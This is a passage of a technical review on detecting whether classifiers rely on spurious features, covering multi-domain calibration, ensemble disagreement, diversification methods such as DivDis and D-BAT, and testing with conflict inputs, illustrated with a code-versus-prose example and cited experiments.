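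Calibration in two domains may not reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious feature, even when the spurious correlation differs between them. Suppose a classifier uses only one spurious feature, which averages $\pm1$ with variance 1 in the first domain and $\pm2$ with variance 2 in the second. The ratio of mean to variance, $m_i/v_i$, is 1 in both, so the classifier can be calibrated in both, although with balanced classes its accuracy is 84 per cent in the first and 92 per cent in the second. In a third domain, where the feature averages $\pm3$ with variance 1, the ratio is 3, so the same classifier is miscalibrated. No linear classifier that is calibrated in all three domains can give the spurious feature any weight, even in combination with stable features.

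The condition of general position excludes such coincidences. Wald and colleagues prove that the sets of domains that fail it have measure zero, so domains with randomly chosen parameters would almost surely satisfy it. But a team does not choose its data sources at random. Identical domains fail the condition, and sources collected in the same way may be nearly identical.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude perfect confounding. Its Gaussian distributions give some probability to every region of feature values, including those where the stable features point to one label and the spurious features to the other. Every domain in the theorem therefore produces conflict inputs.

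### Two sources of code and prose

Suppose a team has two equally large sources of passages, A and B. Half the passages in each are labeled "code", some labels are wrong, and errors are equally common in both directions. The code-based and language-based classifiers both use the confidence map 0.9/0.1. The table shows three situations, with source A's value first in each cell.

| Situation | Labels matching content | Labels matching language | ECE, code-based | ECE, language-based |
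|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to language varies | 90%, 90% | 95%, 85% | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Link to language is constant | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Perfectly confounded | 95%, 85% | 95%, 85% | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |

On the pooled data, both classifiers have an accuracy of 90 per cent, an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.09 in all three situations.

In the first situation, separating the sources reveals the choice. When the language-based classifier outputs 0.9, it is right 95 per cent of the time in A and 85 per cent in B, the same pattern as in the hospitals. This situation requires conflict inputs. The labels in A match language five percentage points more often than they match content, so the two concepts must disagree on at least 5 per cent of A's passages.

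In the second situation, language is as stable as content, so by Lemma 1 both classifiers are invariant and pass the check, even though the concepts may disagree on up to 20 per cent of passages. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) similarly warns that, in image classifiers, a feature that looks stable across the training domains can still be unreliable at test time.

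The third situation extends the equivalence proof to several domains. If $g(x)=h(x)$ for every input that any of the domains can produce, then

$$(E,\,X,\,p_g(X),\,Y)=(E,\,X,\,p_h(X),\,Y),$$

so the two classifiers have the same calibration error in every domain. Either both are calibrated on all the domains or neither is. The sources may differ in topic, passage length or the share of code, and the team may add as many as it likes, but the result is the same as long as every program is in Spanish and every piece of prose is in English.

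This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which requires the spurious features' relation to the label to vary across sources while the stable features' relation stays fixed. Under perfect confounding, language and content match the label equally often in each source, so one relation cannot change without the other.

The third situation also shows that the check can raise a false alarm. The code-based classifier fails it because 5 per cent of labels are wrong in A and 15 per cent in B. Wald and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the domain has no direct effect on the label. Hospitals can break that assumption simply by having different proportions of sick patients. Kina and Petersen note that a calibrated classifier's average score must equal the prevalence of the disease, so calibration fails when prevalence shifts. Suppose a genuine sign of disease appears in 90 per cent of sick patients and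 10 per cent of healthy ones. Where half the patients are sick, 90 per cent of those with the sign have the disease, but where a tenth are sick, only 50 per cent do. A classifier that relied on this sign alone would fail the check, even though doctors want it to use that sign.

Passing the check gives some assurance about new sources. Wald and colleagues point out that a classifier calibrated on several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) derives a related bound, which implies that calibration is likely to carry over to a new domain that resembles a mixture of the old ones. However, no mixture of perfectly confounded sources contains an English program. Adding one source that contains English programs could reveal the choice, and accuracy on those programs would be as informative as calibration.

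### Coloured digits

Wald and colleagues tested the check on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour is the spurious concept. The digit disagrees with the label in 25 per cent of images in every domain. Colour disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of images in one training domain, 20 per cent in the other and 90 per cent in the test domain. A perfect digit-based classifier would therefore be right 75 per cent of the time in every domain, while a colour-based classifier would be right 85 per cent of the time across the two training domains and 10 per cent of the time in the test domain.

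They trained 100 networks with each of three methods: ordinary training; invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain; and their own method, CLOvE, which adds a penalty for calibration error in each training domain. They then compared two ways of choosing a network from the pool.

Choosing by validation accuracy gave a network that scored 85.4 per cent on the training domains and 11.0 per cent on the test domain, almost exactly what a classifier using colour alone would score. The other procedure recalibrated every network and, among those that met a minimum validation accuracy, chose the one with the lowest average ECE across the training domains. When the minimum was below 75 per cent, the chosen network scored 65 per cent on the test domain. Across the trained networks, average ECE had a correlation of −0.92 with test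 accuracy, compared with −0.59 for IRM's penalty.

Here calibration did distinguish networks that relied on colour from those that relied on the digit. But the experiment met the theorem's main requirement by design, since the link between colour and label differed between the two training domains. The procedure was also sensitive to the minimum accuracy. A minimum above 75 per cent excludes the ideal digit-based classifier, and test accuracy dropped sharply when Wald and colleagues set it that high. A team that doesn't know how well the intended concept predicts the label would struggle to choose the minimum.

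A simplified version of the task, with one binary feature for the digit and one for colour, shows how calibration can succeed where IRM's penalty fails. The penalty is zero for several classifiers, and of these, the one with the lowest training loss still uses colour. Of the classifiers compared, only the digit-based one and the constant one have zero calibration error in both domains.

### Hospitals, satellites and online comments

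The other experiments used WILDS, a benchmark of real data from different sources. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier must detect tumours in images from a hospital it was not trained on. In FMoW, the classifier must identify how land or buildings are used in satellite images, and in CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ordinarily trained networks before and after three kinds of adjustment. It covers the unseen hospital in Camelyon17, the worst region in FMoW and the average over demographic groups in CivilComments.

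| Data set | No adjustment | Recalibrated on pooled data | Recalibrated for the worst domain | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| FMoW | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

CLOvE improved accuracy on all three, but the size of the gain on Camelyon17 is uncertain. Each figure averages four training runs, and the unadjusted networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs.

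The gains from recalibration are weak evidence about which concept a classifier adopted. Both kinds of recalibration adjust the predicted probabilities with a function that never reverses their order. In a two-class task such as Camelyon17 or CivilComments, this can change predictions only by moving the cut-off between the classes, so the network relies on the same features as before. Recalibrating on pooled data, ignoring domains, also accounts for most of the improvement on CivilComments and all of the improvement from recalibration on Camelyon17.

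CLOvE retrains the top layers, so it can change which features the network uses. But the WILDS results show only accuracy on new data, not which feature produced it, and nobody had determined by other means which concepts the networks had adopted. Wald and colleagues describe their linear theory, which assumes unlimited data, as a motivation for the method and not a full justification, and they expect that failure cases exist.

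### How different must the sources be?

The less the spurious correlation varies between sources, the more data the check requires. In the first situation with code and prose, the language-based classifier's accuracy differs by ten percentage points between the sources. About 70 verdicts from each source are enough to make this gap twice its standard error. If the gap were one point, the team would need about 7,200 from each, and this number grows without limit as the gap approaches zero.

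Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a similar result about learning stable features in a linear model with Gaussian data. Their measure of diversity, $\gamma$, is how much the spurious features' behaviour differs between domains. Under their conditions, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$. If the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every domain, the stable ones cannot be identified from any amount of data. In simulations, 20 per cent of the selected features were stable when $\gamma$ was 0.1, and 100 per cent were stable when it was 0.6.

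The results on real images are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with IRM rose from 74 to 86 per cent when the domains were more diverse, but it also rose from 68 to 84 per cent with ordinary training, which doesn't use the domains. The "diverse" version of the data also had a much weaker overall link between bird and background, which could explain both gains.

Zhou and colleagues study invariance and do not test calibration itself. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also studies invariance. It evaluates IRM on text data built so that a planted shortcut differs in strength between two training domains and reverses in the test domain.

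A further difficulty is that no real classifier passes the check exactly. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) extend the link between calibration and invariance to approximate calibration. They measure calibration error by squaring the gap at each stated probability, with weights that represent each domain. If the error is at most $\alpha$, adjusting the stated probabilities separately for one domain can reduce the mean squared error there by at most $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. In the first situation, the language-based classifier's calibration error is only 0.0025, and adjusting 0.9 to 0.95 in source A lowers the Brier score only from 0.05 to 0.0475. But a small calibration error across the available sources does not rule out a very large one elsewhere. If language matched the label just 10 per cent of the time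 in a new source, the classifier's accuracy there would be 10 per cent, while its stated probability would still be 0.9.

The check also requires held-out data from each source. A network that fits every training example with near certainty has almost no calibration error on those examples in any domain, whichever features it uses. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting every example this way can lead a classifier to use the wrong features. In their model, the data come from two domains where the strength of the spurious correlation may differ, and there are far more features than examples. For suitable parameter settings, any linear classifier that separates all the training examples by a margin will, with high probability, be wrong at least half the time under some possible strength of the spurious correlation. A method that doesn't require fitting every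 example can learn an accurate and almost invariant classifier from the same data.

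## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal the choice?

A team with only one data source can still train an ensemble, which is a set of classifiers for the same task. The members usually share one network design and differ only in their random starting weights. The team averages their probabilities into a forecast that is often more accurate than any one member's. If the members give different answers to an input, the training data did not determine how to classify it, so developers read disagreement as uncertainty about which model is right. Perfect confounding also leaves open which model is right, so an ensemble seems a natural place to look for signs of it.

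The usual measure of disagreement comes from splitting up an entropy. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of "code" from member $k$ of $K$, and let $\bar p(x)$ be the average over the members. The entropy of a probability, $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. Then

$$H(\bar p(x))=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k(x))+D(x).$$

The left side is the ensemble's total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average uncertainty, and the remainder $D(x)$, known as the mutual information, is their disagreement. Suppose the members' average output for a passage is 0.5. If all ten members output 0.5, $D$ is zero and the passage itself looks ambiguous. If five output 0.99 and five output 0.01, each member is nearly certain and $D$ is 0.92 bits.

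### Members that agree for different reasons

Take an ensemble of ten in which five members follow code and five follow Spanish, all with the same confidence map $m$. On every passage $x$ in the support of $P$, the equivalence proof gives

$$p_1(x)=\dots=p_{10}(x)=m(g(x)),\qquad D(x)=0.$$

The members assign the same probability to every input the training distribution can produce. Averaging them doesn't change that probability, so the ensemble has the same accuracy, ECE and Brier score as each member. An evaluator with held-out data could not distinguish this ensemble from one in which all ten members follow language or all ten follow code.

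Members with different confidence maps disagree slightly in distribution, but the disagreement comes from the maps. If one member gives a Spanish program 0.99 and another gives it 0.9, $D$ is 0.03 bits, whether they follow the same concept or different ones.

As with single networks, the proof doesn't cover members whose confidence varies with how visible a concept is. The two networks in the earlier example gave the Spanish tutorial probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95. As an ensemble, they would have a $D$ of 0.11 bits on the tutorial and zero on a long program with Spanish comments throughout. Someone who ranked the held-out passages by disagreement might notice that one concept is faint in each of the top passages. The two conditions for comparing raw outputs passage by passage apply here too.

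Teney and colleagues trained three networks to answer questions about photographs, with a penalty that pushed each towards different features. The three gave identical answers to most training and validation questions, although they relied on different visual clues. They needed the penalty because different starting weights do not always produce networks that differ much.

### Ten members and a conflict input

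Disagreement becomes informative once the ensemble receives conflict inputs. A code-based member and a language-based one give opposite answers to an English program, and this split is visible even if nobody has labeled the input or suspected that language matters. But the split occurs only if the ensemble contains at least one member of each kind.

Suppose each of ten members independently adopts the spurious concept with probability 0.95. All ten then adopt it with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, while the chance that all ten adopt the intended concept is negligible. The table shows how the ensemble behaves on a conflict input if every member has a confidence of 0.99.

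| Members following the intended concept | Probability | Average confidence in the wrong answer | Disagreement $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 0.89 | 0.41 bits |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.79 | 0.65 bits |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.70 | 0.81 bits |

In the most likely case, the ensemble is wrong, unanimous and as confident as it was in training. A single dissenter lowers the average confidence only from 0.99 to about 0.89. If software settles cases above 0.95 and a person checks the rest, the passage gets checked, but with a cut-off of 0.85 it doesn't. A team that kept only the average has lost its best evidence, the members' separate probabilities. With one dissenter, these give a $D$ of 0.41 bits, compared with zero on every training passage.

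The members' disagreement about the English program shows that the training data permit more than one rule, but it does not identify the intended concept, and a majority vote here almost always picks the wrong one. Unanimity doesn't identify the intended concept either, since ten code-based members would agree with each other on conflict inputs just as ten language-based members do.

If each member adopts the spurious concept with probability 0.95, an ensemble of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member that adopts the other concept. But Scimeca and colleagues found in their colour experiments that networks of the same design tend to prefer the same feature, so the probability may be higher than 0.95. At 0.99, the ensemble needs 299 members for the same chance, and at 1, no number of members is enough.

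### Do shortcuts raise or lower disagreement?

Based on the arithmetic, a strong shortcut should make an ensemble's members agree more, because they all learn it. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, expected the opposite. They reasoned that at most one rule can be true, so when shortcuts are present, each member may learn a different pattern and contradict the others with full confidence.

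They tested this by training ensembles of three networks on handwritten digits pooled into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). In one version of the data, they coloured the whole image according to its class. In another, they added a single coloured pixel. A third version had no cue. In the first two versions, the cue appeared in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of the training images. All the ensembles then classified zeros, which were not in their training data.

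Wimmer and colleagues reported results for the fifth of the zeros with the least confident predictions. When the colour cue was in 95 or 100 per cent of the training images, disagreement on most of these zeros was close to its maximum, meaning that each of the three networks was nearly certain of a different one of the three classes. The single-pixel cue had a similar but weaker effect at 95 per cent, and at 100 per cent the networks began to agree again. Without a cue, confidence and disagreement varied widely from image to image.

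So an obvious shortcut raised disagreement, but a subtle one in every image did not do so reliably. The test images were not conflict inputs, however, because neither the digit nor the colour indicated a class. A zero belongs to none of the three classes, and an unaltered image has none of the colours that marked them. Three networks that all relied on colour could have reacted to its absence in three different ways, yet agreed on a conflict input such as a 2 in the colour of the 7–9 class. The result shows that networks trained with a shortcut can be erratic on unfamiliar inputs, but not that some members had learned the digit and others the colour.

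Wimmer and colleagues caution that members can agree because they have all learned the same shortcut, and that ambiguous data can produce disagreement without any shortcut. They add that the zeros were equally unfamiliar to all the ensembles, yet only those trained with strong shortcuts showed clear disagreement. A team that reads low disagreement as a sign of familiar input could therefore be misled.

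A classifier's uncertainty can fail to flag inputs that break the correlation. This matters in active learning, which uses uncertainty to choose the unlabelled inputs that people label next. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in a simple example with one stable feature and one spurious feature. The data lie mostly along the diagonal where the two features agree, which tilts the classifier's boundary. Many inputs where the features conflict then fall far from the boundary on the wrong side, so the classifier is confidently wrong about them. Active learning passes over these inputs and requests labels for others that the classifier is uncertain about but already classifies correctly.

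They also ran the comparison on coloured digits. A tenth of the 4,000 unlabelled images came from a source in which the link between colour and digit was reversed. To measure uncertainty, they switched off random parts of a single network and compared 100 of the resulting variants, which takes less computation than training an ensemble. When they picked the most uncertain images individually, they needed about 350 labels to reach a worst-group accuracy of 60 per cent and 736 to reach 70 per cent, and they never reached 80. When they averaged the uncertainty over each source and drew images from the most uncertain source, they needed 67 labels to reach 60 per cent, 106 to reach 70 and 427 to reach 80.

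Selecting inputs by their individual uncertainty still did better than random selection, which never reached 60 per cent. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues' explanation is that conflict inputs are more uncertain on average, although many individual ones are not. Averaging uncertainty over a source reveals that difference, but only if conflict inputs are common in that source, and a pool of perfectly confounded images contains no conflict inputs.

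### Agreement among models and disagreement among people

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tests whether networks are uncertain about the same images as people. Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight networks from three design families on each of two image collections, FER+ (facial expressions) and CIFAR-10H (animals and vehicles). Several people had labelled each test image in both collections.

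The eight networks mostly agreed with one another even on images that people labelled differently. On 33.5 per cent of the FER+ images and 50.4 per cent of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks agreed while the human labels differed. The correlation between a single network's uncertainty and human disagreement was between 0.24 and 0.55, and combining the eight networks improved it only modestly.

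The CIFAR-10H figure overstates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each image and a single dissenting vote made it count as disputed. Most of the networks were wrong about only eight of the 5,044 images on which people disagreed but the networks didn't. The problem is more substantial on FER+, where most of the networks were wrong about 103 of 1,195 such images.

Label ambiguity also differs from confounding. A photograph of a face may be ambiguous between sadness and a neutral expression, and more labels would confirm that people see it differently. On a conflict input, such as a Spanish newspaper article that might be classified as computer code, the right answer is clear to people but absent from the training data. Singh and Pakrashi trained all eight networks on one label per image, without information about how divided people were, and regard the networks' confident unanimity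 as the expected result of that practice. The narrower point that applies to confounding is that networks from different families can agree because the same information was missing from their training.

### Training the members to disagree

Separately trained ensemble members may all adopt the same concept, so several groups have tried training them to differ. In 2022, Lee and colleagues proposed one such method, DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"). It uses labelled source data, which may be perfectly confounded, and unlabelled target data from the setting where the classifier will be used.

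DivDis begins with a single network that processes the input and passes the result to two or more "heads", which are small final layers that each output their own prediction. During training, every head has to predict the source labels correctly. At the same time, a penalty pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the target data. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$, training minimises

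$$\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the source data. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The third term keeps each head's overall distribution of predicted labels close to an expected distribution $p(y)$, so that no head can minimize the second term by giving every target input the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance among the three terms.

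Suppose all four combinations of content and language are equally common in the target data and the first head follows language. The table shows the penalty from the second term for each of the four rules that fit the training data.

| Rule of the second head | Mutual information with the first head |
|---|---|
| Follows language | 1 bit |
| "Code" only if the passage is both code and Spanish | 0.31 bits |
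| "Code" if the passage is either code or Spanish | 0.31 bits |
| Follows content | 0 |

The penalty is lowest when the second head follows content. Rewarding plain disagreement would not work as well, because the second head could give the opposite of the first head's answer on every target passage and still depend on language. The mutual information between a head and its exact opposite is 1 bit, the same as between two identical heads.

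In its last stage, DivDis chooses a head. It ranks the target inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are, asks a person to label a few at the top, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right. For code and prose, the top of the list would contain English programs and Spanish articles, and one correct label would be enough. Labelling random target inputs also works but wastes labels on passages where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues also suggest inspecting which part of the input each head attends to. The next section covers this kind of evidence.

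DivDis can separate the two concepts only if the target data contain conflict inputs. If they contain only Spanish code and English prose, any two heads that fit the source data also agree on the target data. The mutual information is then 1 bit for every such pair, so the penalty cannot favour one pair over another, and a person has no disputed inputs to label. DivDis removes the need for labelled conflict inputs during training, but the equivalence proof still applies to it.

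### Results under perfect confounding

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on standard benchmarks after removing every conflict input from the training sets. In the training set of Waterbirds-CC ("complete correlation"), all land birds appear over land and all water birds over water. The unlabelled target images came from the original validation set, where some birds appear over the other background.

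| Method, with two members or heads | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row separates the two stages by giving the plain ensemble the same help in choosing a member that DivDis gets. The gain was about one percentage point. Labels can help in choosing a good member only if the ensemble contains one, and neither of the separately trained networks had learned to rely on the birds.

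In MNIST-CIFAR, each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph, and in the training data every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a truck. The photograph is the intended concept. DivDis scored over 75 per cent on images that mixed digits and vehicles freely, while standard methods did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single label was enough to pick the right head. DivDis also beat ordinary training on completely confounded versions of other benchmarks. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent on one CelebA task, from 41 to 69 per cent on another, and from 23 to 72 per cent on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another and negation words are the spurious concept.

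These results are from 2022, when no other method was designed for complete confounding, so the competing methods were unlikely to do well. Methods such as Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups on which a network does badly, need some conflict inputs in the training data. In a fairer comparison, two simple alternatives also used labelled target images. One added them to the training data and the other retrained the last layer on them. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either with 128.

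Developers can use accuracy on held-out source images to detect a penalty so strong that it damages training, but not to choose between two equally accurate heads. Lee and colleagues tried many values of the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the original Waterbirds data and found that source accuracy rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target images. They concluded that developers could set the weights using source data alone. This finding isn't an exception to the proof, because the original Waterbirds training data include conflict images and the experiment compared settings of a method that already used unlabelled target images.

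The gain was smaller on a naturally occurring shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using unlabelled images in which half the patients had chest drains. For patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, AUROC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737. For those with a drain, it barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902.

Two heads are also too few when more than two concepts are confounded. In another test, each image was a collage of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for each picture scored 99 per cent for handwritten digits, 75 for house numbers, 66 for clothing and 53 for the CIFAR picture of an animal or vehicle. Chance was 50 per cent, and a network trained directly on the CIFAR pictures reached only 69 at that resolution. If the CIFAR picture had been the intended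 concept, the ensemble would have been of almost no use despite its diversity.

### Later tests of diversified ensembles

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how much such methods depend on the unlabelled data. It compares DivDis with D-BAT, which trains one network normally and then a second that must disagree with it on every unlabelled input. Every test assumes that someone picks the best member afterwards, so failures could not come from choosing the wrong member.

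On MNIST-CIFAR with perfectly confounded training data, D-BAT worked best when every unlabelled image was a conflict input, and DivDis worked best when half of them were. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The best proportions differ because D-BAT trains the second network to disagree with the first, while DivDis trains two heads to be independent. Suppose the first network follows language. If all the unlabelled passages are conflict inputs, a second network that always disagrees with it follows content, as the team wants. Two balanced, independent heads agree on half the passages, so DivDis would push its second head to get half of them wrong. If half the passages are conflict inputs, independence is the right target, while D-BAT pushes the second network to reject even Spanish programs as code. As the share of conflict inputs falls to zero, both methods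 drop to chance.

A team would therefore need to know roughly how common conflict inputs are in its unlabelled data before choosing a method, but it usually doesn't know at the start what the spurious concept is. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) takes a more flexible approach, where the learned concepts fit the training data and differ on only some of the unlabelled inputs.

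Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For any $n$ test inputs, there is a set of $2n-1$ rules in which any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is right on more than half. In the smallest interesting case from the code-and-prose grid, the test inputs are one English program and one Spanish article.

| Rule | English program | Spanish article | Accuracy |
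|---|---|---|---|
| Follows language | prose | code | 0% |
| "Code" only if both | prose | prose | 50% |
| "Code" if either | code | code | 50% |
| Follows content | code | prose | 100% |

The first three rules fit the training data perfectly, and any two of them agree on at most one of the two inputs, so they count as a diverse ensemble even though none of them is the intended rule. Real networks can represent far more rules, so a diversified ensemble finds the intended concept only if the network's inductive bias makes it one of the first alternatives that training produces.

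The experiments support this. On Waterbirds-CC and a second data set of household objects, replacing the best network design and pretraining method with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best choice differed between the two data sets, and accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image networks, did not predict which would work. Adding ensemble members did not close the gap. With the second-best choice on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1 per cent with either two or five members, and DivDis's stayed between 48 and 52 per cent.

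Large diversified ensembles also require a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes training members to disagree on supplied unfamiliar inputs as computationally demanding. *DIVERSE* avoids retraining by searching over adjustments to one trained network for variants that match its accuracy but behave differently. Producing candidates this way takes less computation, but someone still has to choose among them.

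In their last experiment, Benoit and colleagues varied the unlabelled images while keeping the training data fixed. They built the data so that the intended rule was perfectly confounded with two others, one that a simple feed-forward network tends to learn and one that ResNet18, a convolutional network, tends to learn. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89 per cent accuracy using the feed-forward network and 57 per cent using ResNet18; with the other set, it reached 55 and 77 per cent. Each network succeeded when the unlabelled images contradicted the rule it tends to learn, and did little better than chance when they contradicted the other network's rule.

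## What other evidence shows which concept a classifier adopted?

The proof that the two classifiers get equal scores assumes that every input comes from the training distribution, and that a score depends only on the inputs, the labels and the stated probabilities. An evaluator can drop the first assumption by running the classifier on an English program, and the second by examining the calculations inside the network. Developers can also tell a network during training which concept to use. This makes the network more likely to adopt that concept, but in-distribution scores still can't show whether it did.

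### Running the classifier on a conflict input

A tester can write a short program with English comments and give it to the classifier. If content and language are the only candidate concepts, the answer "code" means that the classifier follows content, and "prose" means that it follows language. The tester only needs to know that the passage is in English and contains code, which they know because they wrote it. They don't need to label the program or say which concept the designers wanted.

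The classifier's answers can't settle the separate question of which concept its designers intended. Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, illustrates this with photographs in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*. In the training data, every smiling face has the word HAPPY across it and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. Given an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, a typical network might well answer "happy", because the word is more prominent than the expression. That answer is wrong if the developers wanted to recognise emotions but correct if they wanted to read text. To settle which they intended, someone has to label such an image or state the purpose in words. This is easy for a team that has known all along that it wants a code detector.

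One conflict input may not be enough, even with only two concepts. A classifier that follows the content-based rule would label the English program "code", but so would one that answers "code" whenever a passage is either code or Spanish. A Spanish newspaper article separates them, since the first classifier would label it "prose" and the second "code". In practice the second test often adds little. In the 2026 feature-strength study, the median gap between the margins in the two untrained cells was 1.3 nats, which is small compared with typical margins of 5 to 30.

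If a tester can add the spurious feature to existing inputs, the check becomes a rate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for a signal $s$ that accompanied class $j$ in training:

$$\mathrm{score}_j(s)=\Pr\bigl[f(X\text{ with }s\text{ added})=j\;\big|\;f(X)\neq j\bigr].$$

In one data set, a network estimates bone age from hand X-rays, and the X-rays of pre-puberty patients carry a hospital tag. A score of 0.9 would mean that pasting the tag onto older patients' X-rays moves 90 per cent of them into the pre-puberty class.

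These tests can mislead if the conflict input differs from the training data in other ways. An English program from the internet may be much longer than the training passages, and a pasted tag may leave a sharp edge, so the network could be responding to the length or the edge. Some conflict inputs are also hard to obtain. For example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain has to come from a patient doctors have not yet treated.

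### When nobody suspects the rival concept

A tester who hasn't thought of language as a rival concept has no reason to write an English program. The team can still collect passages from other places, label them as code or prose and look for the classifier's errors. This requires labels but no named rival, and it works only if the new passages happen to include conflict inputs. Labelling only the passages that the classifier is unsure about would take less work, but it would miss the conflict inputs that the classifier gets confidently wrong. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues showed that there can be many of these.

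Unlabelled data can help by suggesting what the rival concept is. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an apocryphal story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They fine-tuned an image network on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it separated the training images perfectly. On unlabelled images with a weaker link between tanks and brightness, the clear division disappeared, and the order in which the classifier ranked the images suggested that it was using brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the training labels, and listed the images on which the two classifiers disagreed most. Leask and colleagues say a person could tell the two classifiers' rules apart from the two most extreme images alone. The post gives no accuracy figures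 and doesn't explain the algorithm, so it only illustrates the idea.

The HAPPY/SAD benchmark measures how many conflict images such a method needs. In its labelled set, the word always matches the facial expression, while its unlabelled set contains all four combinations of word and expression. From these sets, an algorithm must produce one classifier that reads the word and another that recognises the expression, without using any information about which combination an unlabelled image shows. A validation set with equal numbers of each combination shows whether it has succeeded, and Aligned AI kept back a similar test set.

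The mix rate is the share of conflict images in the unlabelled set. The benchmark scores a method by the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90 per cent accuracy, and by its average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. The best published results were a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent and an average of 0.903. Mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75, which makes these figures less impressive. For example, if both classifiers read the text, they would average 0.75, because the one judged on text would always be right and the one judged on expressions would be right half the time.

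Aligned AI reported a comparison of its own methods, then unpublished, with DivDis, which tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50 per cent. Daniels, Armstrong, Gorman and colleagues later described a method for the same problem. In *New hackathon*, EffiSciences announced a contest with a similar design, in which the word "old" or "young" appears on photographs of old and young people.

In a comment on the benchmark, a reader described a simple approach that starts by sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters. The labelled images then identify two of the clusters, so the other two must contain the conflict images. Labelling one of those two clusters "happy" and the other "sad" gives the first classifier, and swapping the labels gives the second. The commenter didn't expect this approach to win, and noted that covering every way the concepts could separate might take more than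 two classifiers.

Other methods use a model to name candidate concepts. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model also writes a short true-or-false check that a computer can run on any text. On the code-and-prose data, one check might look for common Spanish words, which would approximate $h$. A second language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. These edits create the conflict inputs that the training data lack. The search can miss any concept that the first model doesn't propose or can't express as such a check.

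*S²COPE* (2026) does something similar for pictures of skin lesions, where coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. Its concept generator produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being given the names of any artefacts. When the team inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had identified correctly, it got 74.9 per cent of them wrong. Filtering out training images with patches and retraining lowered this to 59.9 per cent, so the shortcut was much easier to find than to remove. The method also needed some human knowledge, because the team used patch labels to choose which generated concepts to filter on.

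### Heat maps of the classifier's attention

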